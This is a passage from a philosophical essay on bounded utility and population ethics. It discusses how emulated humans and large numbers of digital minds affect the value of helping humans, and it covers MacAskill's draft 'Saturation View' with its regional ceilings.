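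### Emulations and uploads

If the kinds depend on what a mind is made of, an emulated human belongs with the digital minds. Suppose a woman moves from her brain to a computer and her experience stays the same. In the world just described, relieving her headache is worth 10,000 times as much before the move as after it.

Under the same rule, such a move can be terrible for the world even if it harms no one. Suppose 10<sup>14</sup> digital minds already exist, and the only humans, ten billion of them, could have equally good lives in bodies or as emulations. If they have bodies, the human and digital terms add up to exactly 1. If they are emulations, the human term is zero, and the digital term stays below 1 however many happy digital minds are added, so no number of them could make up for the loss.

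We could instead classify minds by their psychology, so that emulated humans count as human. The woman's headache would then matter as much as before, but the ceiling would no longer protect biological humans' claims, because anyone could dilute them as much as under a single ceiling by copying an emulated human 10<sup>14</sup> times. Intermediate cases are awkward on either rule. If surgeons replaced her neurons one at a time with chips that did the same work, or programmers gradually edited her emulation into something unlike a human, some tiny step would have to move her from one total to the other.

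Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on work with Tarsney, avoids such sharp boundaries. It places experiences in a landscape, with similar experiences close together. Each happy experience adds to its own region and the regions nearby, and each region has its own ceiling. The value of the world is the sum over the whole landscape, with good and bad experiences counted separately. The total still has a ceiling because either the landscape is limited in size or its regions' ceilings shrink fast enough.

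MacAskill's main motive is to avoid what the draft calls the monoculture problem. If we can copy digital minds perfectly, most theories imply that the best use of resources is to find the most efficient happy mind and run it as often as possible. Regional ceilings change this. Suppose there are 1,000 equally large regions that don't overlap, each with a ceiling of 0.001 and a half-way level of 10<sup>9</sup> good lives. If 10<sup>14</sup> happy digital minds all have the same kind of experience, their total utility is about 0.001, but if they are spread evenly over the regions, it is 0.99. A few copies still count almost in full. MacAskill, replying to comments on *The Saturation View*, says that the second copy of a happy life adds almost as much value as the first.

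On this view, uploading a person changes nothing if their experiences stay the same. The view protects human claims from digital minds whose experiences are very different from ours, but not from emulated humans, whose experiences fall in the same regions as ours. It also limits the Egyptology problem, because aliens and ancient people matter to our choices only if their experiences resemble those we could affect. The draft accepts the part of this problem that remains. If trillions of exact replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed, MacAskill thinks it would be natural to value something new more highly than another replica.

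The problem returns if the universe is large enough. One reader objected that an infinite and varied universe would already contain every possible type of experience infinitely often, so nothing we did could add value. The draft acknowledges that a fully saturated landscape "may well be the world we live in". MacAskill prefers to respond by letting additional lives count for infinitely small amounts, which would break ties between otherwise equal worlds.

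### What is lost with the background

A vast background population makes a ceiling on the value of the whole universe behave almost additively, so leaving out the background removes that effect. The table assumes that K is 10<sup>12</sup>, that there are 10<sup>10</sup> good lives here, and that 1.5 × 10<sup>54</sup> digital minds beyond our reach certainly have good lives. It also counts all the good lives here as part of the difference humanity makes.

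| What the ceiling covers | Value of helping one human once 10<sup>14</sup> digital minds exist here, relative to before | Bednets or hardware research? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole universe | Practically unchanged | Research, by 100,000 to 1 |
| Our causal future | 1/10,000 | Bednets, by 990 to 1 |
| The difference humanity makes | 1/10,000 | Bednets, by 990 to 1 |
| The difference one donor makes | Unchanged | Bednets, by 1,000 to 1 |
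| Each kind of being separately | Unchanged | Bednets, by about 10<sup>79</sup> to 1 |

When the ceiling covers our causal future or the difference humanity makes, the total starts near zero, where the curve is steep. A sure rescue then adds a lot of utility, which protects against long shots, but a huge digital population can use up most of the remaining room, which dilutes human claims. Anyone who wants the protection has to accept the dilution. A ceiling on the difference each donor makes keeps the protection without the dilution, but it leads to stochastically dominated choices and to worse results for the aims everyone shares. Separate ceilings for humans and digital minds also protect human claims, but only by giving digital ones almost no weight.

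If someone is certain that the vast background population exists, restricting the bounded view to our causal future also brings back the severe discount on digital minds whose sentience is in doubt. A universe-wide ceiling would not impose that discount.

Much smaller numbers would also begin to matter. A trillion digital minds with good lives would reduce the utility of helping any one being in our causal future to about a quarter of what it was before.
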